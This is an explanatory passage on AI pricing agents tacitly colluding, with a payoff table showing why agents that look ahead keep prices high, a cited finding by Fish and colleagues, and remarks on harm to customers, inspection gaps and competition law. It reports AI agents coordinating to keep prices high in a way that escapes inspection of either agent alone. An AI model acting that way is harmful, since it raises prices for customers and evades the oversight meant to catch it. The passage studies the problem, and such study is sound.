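| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 50 | 50 |
| First low, second high | 60 | 20 |
| Both low | 35 | 35 |

A seller that cuts its price earns 10 more in the first round. If the rival then cuts its price too, both earn 35 per round from then on. After two rounds, the first seller has made 95, compared with 100 if it had kept its price high. An agent that looks more than one round ahead therefore has a reason to keep its price high if it expects the rival to respond. Fish and her colleagues found evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

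Two AI agents can harm customers together without being loyal to each other, and human managers sometimes behave in the same way. Each agent is doing what its owner asked, and an inspector who examined either one alone might find nothing wrong. The customers never see the agents' instructions. Competition law in many countries mainly targets agreements between firms, and in this case the firms may not have made one.

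If many firms use the same model, high prices may become easier to sustain because each copy could predict fairly well how the others will respond. Economists could test this by comparing markets where all sellers use the same model with markets where sellers use models from different developers.
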